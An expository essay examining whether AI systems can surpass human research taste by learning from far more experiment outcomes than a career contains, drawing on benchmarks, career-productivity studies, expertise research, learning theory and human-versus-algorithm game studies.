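# Can AI learn research taste from more outcomes than any human career contains?

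## The argument and its premises

Research taste is the skill of judging, before anyone has done the work, which ideas or experiments will prove worthwhile. A machine-learning team may have fifty plausible changes to its training recipe and enough computing power to try six. People with taste tend to include the good ones in their six. Some writers on AI expect machines to surpass people at this, mainly because a scientist sees the results of perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, while an AI system could learn from millions of recorded experiments.

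Many authors use the term more broadly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, counts choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results as taste. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (which problem to take up, which anomaly deserves a second look) and tactical taste (how to design an experiment and read its result). Nearly all of these activities involve forecasting, since the choice of a problem or an experiment depends on a guess about a result nobody has seen yet. Interpretation comes after the result, but it determines what the researcher brings to the next forecast, and the argument from numbers is about how good those forecasts become.

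### Why better choices matter

Experiments in AI need compute, meaning time on costly processors, and a team that writes code a hundred times faster still has to wait for the processors. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of the *AI 2027* scenario on the pace of progress once AI can do the coding, therefore separates implementing experiments from selecting them. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that without better selection, automated research would hit sharply diminishing returns, because hardware is limited and results take time to arrive. Better selection can substitute for extra compute if, as they argue, a researcher who picks experiments N times as valuable makes N times the progress on the same machines, whatever happens to the rest of the research process.

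Little is known about how much people differ in this skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 for experiment selection alone. These guesses appear in a forecast that its authors call heavily intuitive and replaced with a new model in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn have since measured taste by the processor time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours on one processor and a model needs 20, the model counts as having twice the expert's taste. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Their eight tasks run on a single processor, have quick and clean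 scores, and come with the problem already chosen. The result also doesn't show where the skill came from, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it may be a by-product of general improvement in the models. So a machine may already beat experts at one part of taste without having learned it in the way the argument from numbers describes.

### Runs, comparisons and projects

"Outcome" can mean three things of very different size, as a case from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) shows. For that paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues assembled 2,653 experiment records, each describing an experiment's setting, the change tried and the measured result. One setting is Nanochat, a recipe for training a small language model with 149 million parameters. The recipe already uses Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a network's weights during training), and one of the changes tested was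 a variant of Muon.

A run trains the model once with the variant, and its outcome is the resulting score. The score is in bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. A single score means little without another to compare it with. On Nanochat, each record took an average of about 20 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

The outcome of a comparison is the difference between the run with the change and the run without it. For the Muon variant, the gain was −0.036 bits per byte, which means it made the model worse. A researcher learns nothing from a comparison if the difference is smaller than the chance variation between two identical runs. Jaffe and Sherburn report that in the strongest human attempts they reviewed, the expert measured this variation in the first experiment and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude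 Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

A project's outcome answers the question that its comparisons were meant to help answer. Suppose (the case is invented from here on) that a company tries the Muon variant because it wants a better optimizer for its next large model. In the routine Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, a team debugs an idea in miniature runs, tests it in small ones, scales up the ideas that do well and eventually builds the best of them into the big training run. The company learns only then whether the months of work on optimizers were worthwhile. A team in their sketch does about one small run a week, so half a year of work would yield 26 small runs, somewhat fewer comparisons and one project outcome.

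The popular contrast of dozens with millions counts projects for humans but runs or comparisons for machines. Thirty projects against a million records is a ratio of about 33,000 to one. But if each project includes 26 small runs, the human total is 780 runs and the ratio falls to about 1,300 to one. Counting miniature runs or colleagues' results would lower it further, though the machine would keep a large lead. Counting by project instead reduces the machine's total. If the lessons that matter come from whole projects, a million runs may contain only some tens of thousands of them.

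### Five premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early form of the argument in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He describes an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, and a senior researcher who kept replying that they were unnecessary because the results were predictable. He attributes the researcher's ability to predict results to years of trying things out on models, and says AI systems could acquire superhuman intuitions of the same kind, for example by training to predict the results of millions of experiments.

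Oliver Sourbut worked out the reasoning more fully in 2025. He argued that nobody is born with a feel for which experiments on a new material will be informative, and that researchers master a field's taste only through experience in it. AI systems have an advantage in principle, because copies can share their observations directly, and the total could far exceed what the longest-lived human expert has seen. Sourbut treats taste as a stock that builds up and wears out, and he left open how high its upper limit is. He added that a machine would have to either draw on the taste people already have, much of it unwritten or secret, or learn by doing research itself.

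Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A researcher acquires taste by seeing how research choices turn out.
2. A person sees few such outcomes in a career.
3. A machine can see very many.
4. The many outcomes are informative about the choices that matter.
5. A machine extracts enough from each outcome.
6. Therefore a machine can come to surpass people at research taste.

Most of the argument's appeal comes from premises 2 and 3, which contrast the few outcomes a human sees in a career with the many an AI could learn from. Those premises alone prove nothing about skill. A weather station, for example, can't forecast even though it logs more temperatures than any forecaster will ever read.

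Each premise has its critics. People learn a great deal from teachers, theory and general knowledge before they have results of their own, which counts against the claim that taste comes from outcomes (premise 1). If most taste comes from those sources, more outcomes may supply only the smaller part of it. Some working scientists support the claim that people see few outcomes (premise 2). The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, for example, stresses how scarce feedback on research choices is. But the claim is weaker if runs count as outcomes as well as projects. Whether machines can see very many outcomes (premise 3) depends on whether people have kept records and are willing to share them. Frontier-scale runs, those near the largest compute budget of their time, pose a further difficulty because few have been done.

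Premise 4, that the outcomes are informative about the choices that matter, draws the most criticism. A thousand records of slightly different learning rates on one small model provide far fewer than a thousand separate lessons. Published results lean towards successes, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The objection to premise 5 is that machines learn less than people do from each example. Experiments test this by training models on published results or by having them use past runs to choose the next one.

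The effects of these objections multiply together, so the number of records alone settles little. If only one in a hundred of a million records is independent of the others, 10,000 remain, and if a tenth of those bear on the decisions a leading laboratory faces, 1,000 remain. If the machine learns a fiftieth as much from each as a person would, it ends up with the equivalent of 20 human-sized lessons, fewer than the person's 30 projects. Learning a twentieth as much would give it 50. These figures are invented, and learning does not really add up in a straight line, but the calculation shows how three discounts, none of them absurd, can erase a lead of 33,000 to one, and how a modest change in one of them can put the machine ahead again.

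### What a learner brings to an outcome

How much a learner gets from an outcome depends on its prior, which is what it believes or assumes before seeing that outcome. A cook who has never baked already expects a hotter oven to bake bread faster, so they don't need to bake ten loaves to learn this.

For the Muon variant, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the gain from a description of the recipe and the proposed change, without any experiment records. It forecast −0.035 bits per byte, and the measured gain was −0.036. A simple statistical method that predicts from the results of the most similar past changes forecast a gain of +0.018. Its records came from other settings, where such changes had mostly helped, and it could not detect that the starting recipes differed. This is one case, picked as an illustration, and on average records from other settings improved the language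 model's ranking of changes. But it shows that a learner with a good prior and no records can predict better than one that has records but lacks such a prior. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) studies this starting intuition, the forecasts a model makes on a new task before it has any records.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per outcome observed. Two apprentices who watch the Muon variant fail could learn different amounts from it. One notes that this variant is bad on Nanochat. The other knows that the recipe already used Muon, and concludes that a change which helps a plain recipe may hurt one that already has something similar. The second apprentice can apply that lesson to hundreds of later choices, and got it from the same outcome by already knowing more about the recipe. Premise 5 is therefore partly a claim about the machine's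 prior knowledge.

A language model can learn from records through training, which changes its weights so that what it learns persists. It can also learn in context, with its weights unchanged, from records placed in the prompt, the text it reads before answering. The model then uses those records only for that answer. Wang and colleagues tested in-context learning, in one setting by putting 320 records in the prompt and asking for forecasts of 160 changes the model had not seen. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was 0.90, compared with 0.62 without the records, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement on the order and 0 means none.

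The model in that experiment could take in hundreds of records, but not millions. It could read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a million records would get about one token each. To learn from millions of outcomes, a model must either be trained on most of them or have some way to pick out the few hundred relevant to the case at hand. Wang and colleagues name training on large collections of research data as their long-term goal.

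### Three routes to better choices

Sourbut holds that an AI system needs at least one of three things to choose experiments better than people do. It could observe far more experiments, learn more from each one than a person does (superhuman sample efficiency), or start from weak taste and make up for it with very long deliberation, though he suspects that the returns to deliberation diminish steeply. The argument from numbers relies on the first route. It can hold even if the AI learns less per outcome than a person does, provided that this shortfall is smaller than the AI's lead in useful outcomes.

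Observation improved forecasts more than deliberation did in a test by Wang and colleagues, which used small language models of the OLMo3 family. Raising the forecasting model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. But forecasting the result of a change that someone else has proposed is only part of research, and deliberation may help more with thinking up the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions in advance and search the literature more widely, and its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at about 50% higher cost. The 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

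AI systems can gain more observations without running more experiments. Sourbut points out that a company might give its AI systems the logs of past research, or interviews with its researchers. The relevant comparison would then be with the combined experience of the AI's human colleagues. He thinks this is larger than the AI's own, though most of it is unwritten and spread across many people.

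## How many outcomes a scientist learns from

The claim that people see few outcomes (premise 2) usually comes with a figure of dozens of projects in a career. Data on papers per career give that figure some support. Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, reconstructed the careers of 1.5 million scientists who stopped publishing between 1955 and 2010. The men published 13.2 papers on average and the women 9.6. The difference was largely because the men's careers lasted longer. Both groups published about 1.3 papers a year, which would come to about 26 over 20 years.

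Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied physicists with careers of at least 20 years in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). Their fitted curves imply that the typical physicist published about 28 to 37 papers in the *Physical Review* journals. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016), Way, Morgan and colleagues collected 200,476 publications by 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada, or about 82 each. Many of those professors were still in mid-career, and a fifth of the 2,453 had written about half of the papers.

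### A count for one researcher

Papers are a poor proxy for project outcomes. Most have several authors, only some of whom chose the question, and a failed project often produces no paper. Estimating the number of outcomes therefore requires some assumptions beyond the published figures.

Suppose a machine-learning researcher works for 20 years and signs 80 papers, close to the average in the data of Way and colleagues. If they led the projects behind a third of those papers, or 27, and abandoned one project for every two published, they led about 40 projects. At the same rate, the other 53 papers imply about 80 projects that they worked on under someone else's lead. If they also follow five of their colleagues' projects a year closely enough to learn how they ended, that adds another 100.

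For runs, the count uses the pace in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch. Reading five papers a week is a guess.

| Level | Assumption | Count over 20 years | With a different assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects led | A third of 80 papers, plus one abandoned project for every two published | 40 | 13 with 26 papers; 120 if they led all 80 |
| Projects watched closely | The other joint projects, plus five of colleagues' a year | 180 | 80 without colleagues' projects |
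| Runs launched | One a week | 1,040 | 10,400 at ten a week |
| Papers read | Five a week, 50 weeks a year | 5,000 | 1,000 at one a week |

Only the number of papers signed comes from published data, but no reasonable change to the assumptions would bring all four rows down to dozens. That popular figure is about right for projects led, too low for projects watched, and far too low for runs and papers.

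The size of the machine's lead depends on which row we compare it with. At 26 runs per project, a million runs equal about 38,000 projects. That is roughly 960 times as many as the researcher led, but only 175 times as many as they led or watched. If each paper they read contains ten comparisons, they have seen 50,000 comparisons, and a million recorded ones would be only 20 times as many. But their reading gives them little advantage over a language model, because the model's training text includes many of the same papers. One person's projects also tend to resemble each other, so 40 projects provide fewer than 40 separate lessons.

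### Slow feedback and second-hand outcomes

Like Sourbut, Nanda thinks people mostly learn taste from experience. He compares this to training a neural network that starts out poor and gets very little data. An experiment can give a result within hours or days, but a researcher may wait months to learn whether the idea behind it was good, and possibly years to learn whether a whole research direction was. He therefore expects people to become good at designing experiments well before they become good at choosing projects. His evidence is his own experience as a researcher and mentor in interpretability, a young field that studies what happens inside neural networks.

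Delay reduces the number of outcomes a scientist can use. Suppose the hypothetical researcher starts two projects a year and learns two years later whether each was worth doing. After five years they have made ten choices but know how only six turned out. The other four results come too late to guide any choice made in those five years.

Researchers get the most detail from the outcomes of their own projects, because they know what they expected, which alternatives they passed over and what went wrong along the way. But they see only the results of the projects they chose, and the ones they turned down might have gone better.

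Observing a colleague's project takes far less effort than running one's own, and an observer who works nearby hears about failures that never reach a journal. But the observer has made no forecast of their own, so after hearing how the project ended, they can easily believe they would have predicted it.

Mentors give the quickest feedback. In an hour's conversation, a mentor might comment on ten ideas, each of which would take months to test. A student who did this weekly for five years would hear roughly 2,500 verdicts, over 60 times the number of projects the invented researcher leads in a career. But these verdicts are forecasts, so the student picks up the mentor's errors along with the mentor's judgement. Nanda still thinks mentors may speed up the development of taste more than anything else. He advises students to predict the mentor's answer before asking and to look into any difference.

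Papers are the most plentiful source of outcomes and the most heavily filtered. Nanda calls them a biased dataset and warns that many contain serious flaws. They also leave out most of the choices behind the work, such as the designs the team tried first. Nanda suggests predicting a paper's methods and results before reading them, so that the reader has a forecast to check, as they would in their own project.

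### When experience makes intuition reliable

Many people gain decades of experience without gaining judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgement, while his co-author Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who judge well under pressure. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under such conditions.

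Nurses in neonatal intensive care units work in such an environment. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using cues they could not at first put into words. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

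Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked" and environments where feedback is accurate "kind". Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked and grew more confident with each new case.

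Choosing the next small run meets the two conditions fairly well. The recipe changes little from week to week, the score arrives soon, and the researcher can repeat a run to see how much of a difference is due to chance. Choosing a problem for the next two years meets them badly, because the result comes late and it's often unclear whether a failure was due to the idea, the execution or bad luck.

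A researcher may therefore have good taste in experiments and poor taste in problems. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. In a review, James Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions with expertise and among those without it, because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. He listed physicists and mathematicians only among those with expertise, but skill at solving a physics problem doesn't guarantee skill at choosing one to work on. Researchers also can't tell where their taste is good from how sure they feel, since Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be an unreliable sign of accuracy. Nanda has noticed that researchers generally develop conviction long before their intuitions are correct.

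Research can also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. When the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's anecdote tells an intern that an experiment is unnecessary, nobody runs it, so nobody finds out whether the advice was wrong. Ideas that a laboratory's leaders favour tend to get its best people and the most compute, which helps them succeed whatever their merit. A machine that learned from the laboratory's records would face the same problem, because those records would not include the rejected experiments. It could avoid this only by running some of those experiments itself.

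AI may have the greatest advantage where people learn badly from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein argue that people miss weak cues and use them inconsistently, whereas a statistical method can detect them and applies them the same way every time. When cues are simple and valid, people usually find them, given enough experience and quick feedback. If this carries over to research, a large collection of outcomes would help most with choices like which problem to take up, though accuracy might still be low. Building such a rule also requires a measurable criterion of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that the rule won't soon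 be obsolete. The stability requirement is hard to meet in AI research, where the standard recipe may change within a year or two.

Consistency can improve judgment even without any data on outcomes. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's diagnoses, with no information about which were correct. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to, because they applied the clinicians' judgment more consistently. By analogy, a model trained only to copy a good researcher's choices might choose somewhat better than the researcher, even with no data on how those choices turned out.

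### Whether scientists improve with experience

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. If scientists acquire taste by seeing outcomes, one might expect their later papers to be better than their early ones. The study covered 2,887 physicists, each with at least ten papers, a career of 20 years or more and at least one paper every five years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations ten years after publication. Sinatra and colleagues call the pattern the random-impact rule, and found that it also held in six other disciplines. Average impact per year did rise during the careers of the most successful scientists. But it rose just as much when the researchers shuffled the order of each scientist's papers, which means that the rise came from publishing more papers a year and so having more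 chances at a highly cited one.

This test is fairly sensitive. Suppose a scientist writes 40 papers, and the typical paper in the second half draws 20% more citations than the typical paper in the first. Given the spread of citations in these data, the best paper would fall in the second half about 61% of the time, by a rough calculation. Across 2,887 careers, a difference that large from 50% would be easy to detect.

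Sinatra and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a paper's citations equal Q × p. Here p is the potential of the project, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution, and Q is specific to the scientist. A scientist who writes 100 papers can expect the most cited one to reach about 30 citations if their Q is 1.2, and about 250 if it is 10. To test whether Q changes over time, the researchers estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of these scientists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

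The model assumes that all scientists draw projects from the same distribution, so it has no separate term for taste in projects. If a scientist regularly chose better projects and collected more citations as a result, the calculation would assign the difference to Q. Q may therefore include taste, mixed with such things as technical skill, funding and reputation, and Sinatra and colleagues say that its origin remains unknown. Q may not even measure ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that if scientists copied many of their citations from other papers' reference lists, this alone could explain why some people have many highly cited papers.

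Other data are less favorable to the idea that taste grows. *All downhill from the PhD?* (Thelwall and Fairclough, 2020) followed 5,825 US researchers who published for at least 16 years. Their papers' citation impact, adjusted for field and year, started above the US average and ended below it, though a decline in self-citation may explain part of the fall. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,611 US faculty members in the five years before and after tenure, a permanent post. Their most-cited paper tended to come before tenure, while comparison groups of researchers off the tenure track followed the random-impact rule.

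None of this shows that taste stays the same. Citations can fall because a scientist's aims have changed, and Tripodi and colleagues found that faculty did more novel and risky work after tenure. Taste may also improve in ways that citations per paper don't measure. A scientist who abandons fewer projects, or reaches the same result with half the experiments, has better taste in the sense that matters when compute is scarce, but a list of publications won't show it. Some of the rise in papers per year could come from better taste, although larger research groups would have the same effect.

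A doctoral student's first papers often follow a supervisor's choice of problem, so they may already reflect decades of someone else's experience. Sinatra and colleagues point out that their physicists had survived many rounds of selection. People who began with poor taste and might have improved most had perhaps left the field. Because a scientist competes for citations with colleagues who are learning too, everyone could improve without anyone getting a larger share.

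### Hot streaks and noisy lessons

Later work found that a scientist's high-impact papers cluster more than the random-impact rule suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as expected by chance. The paper attributes this to hot streaks, periods in which someone's work has much more impact than usual. About 90% of the scientists had at least one, most often lasting around 3.7 years. A streak can begin at any point in a career, which is why the single best paper seems to fall at random. Afterwards, impact drops back to about its old level. A general skill at choosing projects should not disappear after four years, but skill that depends on knowing one topic well might, once the scientist has used up the topic's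 best questions.

*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens just before a streak. Scientists tended to spread their work over several topics beforehand and concentrate on fewer once the streak began. When exploration was followed by concentration, the chance of a streak starting was 19.2% above baseline, while either one alone was associated with a below-baseline chance. The topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. This is consistent with scientists trying several directions, learning from the results which one is promising, and then committing to it. If so, a handful of first-hand outcomes did improve a choice, at least within one field. But the evidence is correlational, and scientists also worked in larger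 teams during their streaks, which may explain some of the extra citations.

Scientists may also fail to improve because their own results are too noisy to learn from. Sinatra and colleagues estimate that differences between papers by the same person account for about 82% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), and lasting differences between people account for the rest. Suppose a scientist works on two kinds of project, one of which typically draws 50% more citations than the other. To detect that difference with the confidence scientists usually require, they would need about 45 papers of each kind, more than most publish in 20 years. A statistical method would detect it easily with several thousand records of each kind.

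The flat careers therefore fit two opposite views of the argument from numbers. There may be little to learn about taste from outcomes, in which case a million of them would help a machine less than the argument supposes. Or there may be a good deal to learn, but only for a learner who sees many more outcomes than a person can. The second view fits the noise in citations, but it treats each project as producing a single number, and a scientist who understands why a project failed learns more than that.

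## Why people learn so much from few examples

A learner with good prior knowledge needs fewer outcomes, and learning theory has a formula for how many fewer. Suppose two learners must predict which changes to a training recipe will help. The first recognises 100 kinds of change and assumes nothing about how they relate, so any combination of "helps" and "hurts" is possible and it must consider 2^100 rules. The second already knows that the 100 kinds fall into ten families whose members all behave alike, so it must consider only 2^10, or 1,024, rules.

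If |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, this many examples will be enough:

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the risk they accept of ending up with a rule that has a higher error rate. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first learner needs about 724 examples and the second about 100.

The formula comes from bounding the chance that a bad rule agrees with all m examples. A rule that errs more than 10% of the time has less than a 90% chance of agreeing with any one example, so its chance of agreeing with all m is below 0.9^m. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them agrees with all m is at most |H| × 0.9^m, and the formula gives an m large enough to bring this below 5%. Each halving of the set of rules reduces the number of examples needed by about seven, so knowing the families, which halves the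 set 90 times, reduces it by 624.

The formula gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, but a learner may need fewer. If the 100 kinds of change are equally common, about 270 examples would do. The formula also assumes that one of the rules is exactly right, that outcomes contain no noise, and that the examples are independent draws from the same source as the cases the learner will face later. Research breaks all of these assumptions to some degree. Noise alone increases the number of examples needed. To estimate every rule's error rate to within ten percentage points, again with 95% confidence, the standard formula requires about 3,650 examples for 2^100 rules and 530 for 2^10. And if the families are wrong, the second learner has excluded the true rule and cannot recover it with more data.

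Here the prior cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of seven, which is small compared with a lead of thousands to one. But a learner that starts with weaker assumptions needs many more examples. A network with a million on-off settings can express up to 2^1,000,000 rules, for which the formula gives 6.9 million examples, about 69,000 times as many as for 2^10. Real networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, because training favours some rules over others. Still, a prior could in principle more than offset the 33,000-to-one lead in the popular contrast.

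### Taking people's priors away

An experimenter can make some of a person's assumptions about the world useless, even though nobody can list them all. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it to hide familiar cues without changing the underlying game. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

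| Version | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two ladders or platforms alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
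| All object cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped people, but they lost more time when they could no longer see which things were objects or assume that similar-looking things behave alike. With every cue hidden, they wandered almost at random. Many gave up before finishing, so the 20-minute figure may understate the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game to compare people with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Forty people finished the game in about 3,000 actions on average, and another forty needed 6,500 when it was redrawn to hide what the objects were. The algorithm took about 4 million actions on either version, because it started with no knowledge of what objects look like. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people on the original game and about 600 times as many on the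 redrawn one. Part of people's remaining advantage came from knowledge they could still use in the redrawn game, such as that things fall and that games have goals.

Priors can also lead people to collect less reward. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it happened to find prizes hidden in the empty space.

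In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues had people play one of four unfamiliar Atari games for at least 15 minutes. In three of the games, players matched a professional tester who had practised for two hours. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that DDQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, had reached after 115 hours. The games were balanced between two in which the algorithm was still behind people after 920 hours and two in which it was ahead.

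For one game, Frostbite, the researchers blurred the birds, fish and other animals so that players could not recognise them. First-game scores did not fall (417 points on average, against 356 with normal graphics, a difference well within chance). Recognising a bird tells the player little, because Frostbite's birds push the player around, which no real bird could do. This would explain why blurring did no harm here, although plain blocks did in the other study. Prior knowledge helps only as far as the new task resembles the experience it came from. Reading the game's manual raised the first score to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. Either helped about as much as five minutes of practice.

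*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) made a larger comparison, between 300 people and the algorithm DDQN on 90 simple games. It measured efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few steps that took. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. The researchers caution that DDQN wasn't designed to learn fast. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still choosing actions at random.

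They also built EMPA, a program that starts with assumptions like a person's. It assumes that the world is made of objects that move, collide, and push or destroy one another, and it searches for the rules that best explain its observations. On 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was between one-tenth and ten times that of people. Even with only ten kinds of object, its set of possible games contains more than 3.6 × 10^37, but the formula above would require only about 895 examples for a set of that size. EMPA had one large advantage, which was that it received a list of the objects on the screen and did not have to learn to identify them from the image.

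An algorithm can learn Atari games quickly without an inborn idea of objects. In 2021, EfficientZero scored higher than the human tester on average across 26 games after two hours of play on each, about as much practice as the tester had. It started from scratch, but it learned a model of each game and used that model to plan.

### Knowing why, and choosing the next test

In the smaller game of Dubey and colleagues, neither the people nor the algorithm received any reward before the end. People must have learned from what they saw during play, such as which jump killed them. Standard reinforcement learning makes poor use of such events when they come without a reward. Two common methods were still far from solving the game after 10 million steps, and the algorithm that succeeded was also designed to seek out surprising situations.

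A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Any learner that sees only such results needs at least 100 of them to pick one rule out of 2^100. If each result comes after an attempt with 10,000 actions, the learner needs at least a million actions. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared learning this way to sucking supervision through a straw. Training on the final score rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes, whereas a person looks back and works out which parts went well.

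A researcher can do the same with a failed experiment. Suppose a new optimizer produces a bad final score, and the log shows that training went normally until the learning rate peaked, when the error jumped. The researcher suspects that the steps were too large and doesn't give up on the optimizer. A learner that saw only the score would count the run as evidence against the optimizer.

Understanding also carries over to new goals. The 2016 paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* conjectures that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a different objective with little or no further practice, because knowledge of how the game works doesn't depend on what counts as winning. Similarly, a researcher who knows why an optimizer uses too much memory can use that knowledge when the laboratory's priority changes from speed to cost, while a table of speed scores would be of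 little help.

The explanation may be wrong, since a jump in the error can have several causes. The researcher can choose the next run to distinguish between them, for instance by repeating the last one with a lower learning rate and nothing else changed. Well-chosen tests can save many runs. Suppose training fails above some unknown learning rate, and the limit is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds it in ten runs. Testing ten learning rates picked at random would leave, on average, about a sixth of the range in doubt.

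EMPA plans its actions to bring together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, because those contacts teach it the most. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this strategy with random exploration, the program failed badly at games that require a long sequence of moves before anything informative happens.

AI can have both advantages too. A language model can read a training log and propose the run that would settle a doubt. But it would have neither advantage if it learned from a million records of only settings and scores, because the records would leave out the reasons and someone else would have chosen the experiments.

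### The data gap in language, and what pretraining buys

Language models need far more text than children do. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. That comes to between 30 million and 200 million words by age 20, and heavy reading might raise the upper figure to 400 million. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) trained on about 500 billion tokens, and later models trained on trillions. These models therefore train on at least a thousand times as much language as a well-read adult has encountered, and up to a hundred thousand times as much as a child who hears little speech.

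Frank considers three explanations, which may all be true. Evolution may have equipped infants with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. Children also see, touch and hear the things that words refer to, and they learn from people who talk with them and adjust to them. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues emphasise that children learn by actively engaging with the world, according to Technology Networks. Frank adds that some of the gap between children and models may come from testing models on harder tasks than those given to children.

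The word counts also don't measure how much the child and the model each learn from their data. A five-year-old can't write code or explain a chemical reaction, but a model learns to do both from the same text that teaches it grammar. Much of that text therefore gives the model knowledge the child doesn't have.

The main reply on behalf of machines is that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, can play the part that evolution, childhood and schooling play for a person. Pretraining uses examples very inefficiently, but a company has to do it only once, and the resulting prior carries over to every later task. Sourbut accepts that ordinary weight training appears much less sample-efficient than human learning, but he speculates that AI systems may match or exceed people through in-context learning or light further training. Wang and colleagues got large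 gains from in-context learning by placing records in a prompt.

Further weight training need not be slow either, since a few examples can sometimes be enough to change the weights usefully. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys results on the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a handful of coloured grids. It reports that a model trained on a single puzzle while solving it could outperform pretrained models that did no such training.

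### Learning unfamiliar games in 2026

The newest puzzles in that series test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar environment from its own actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols, and allowed only the knowledge of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and agents that people seem to have from early childhood. The games therefore favour learners with a human prior.

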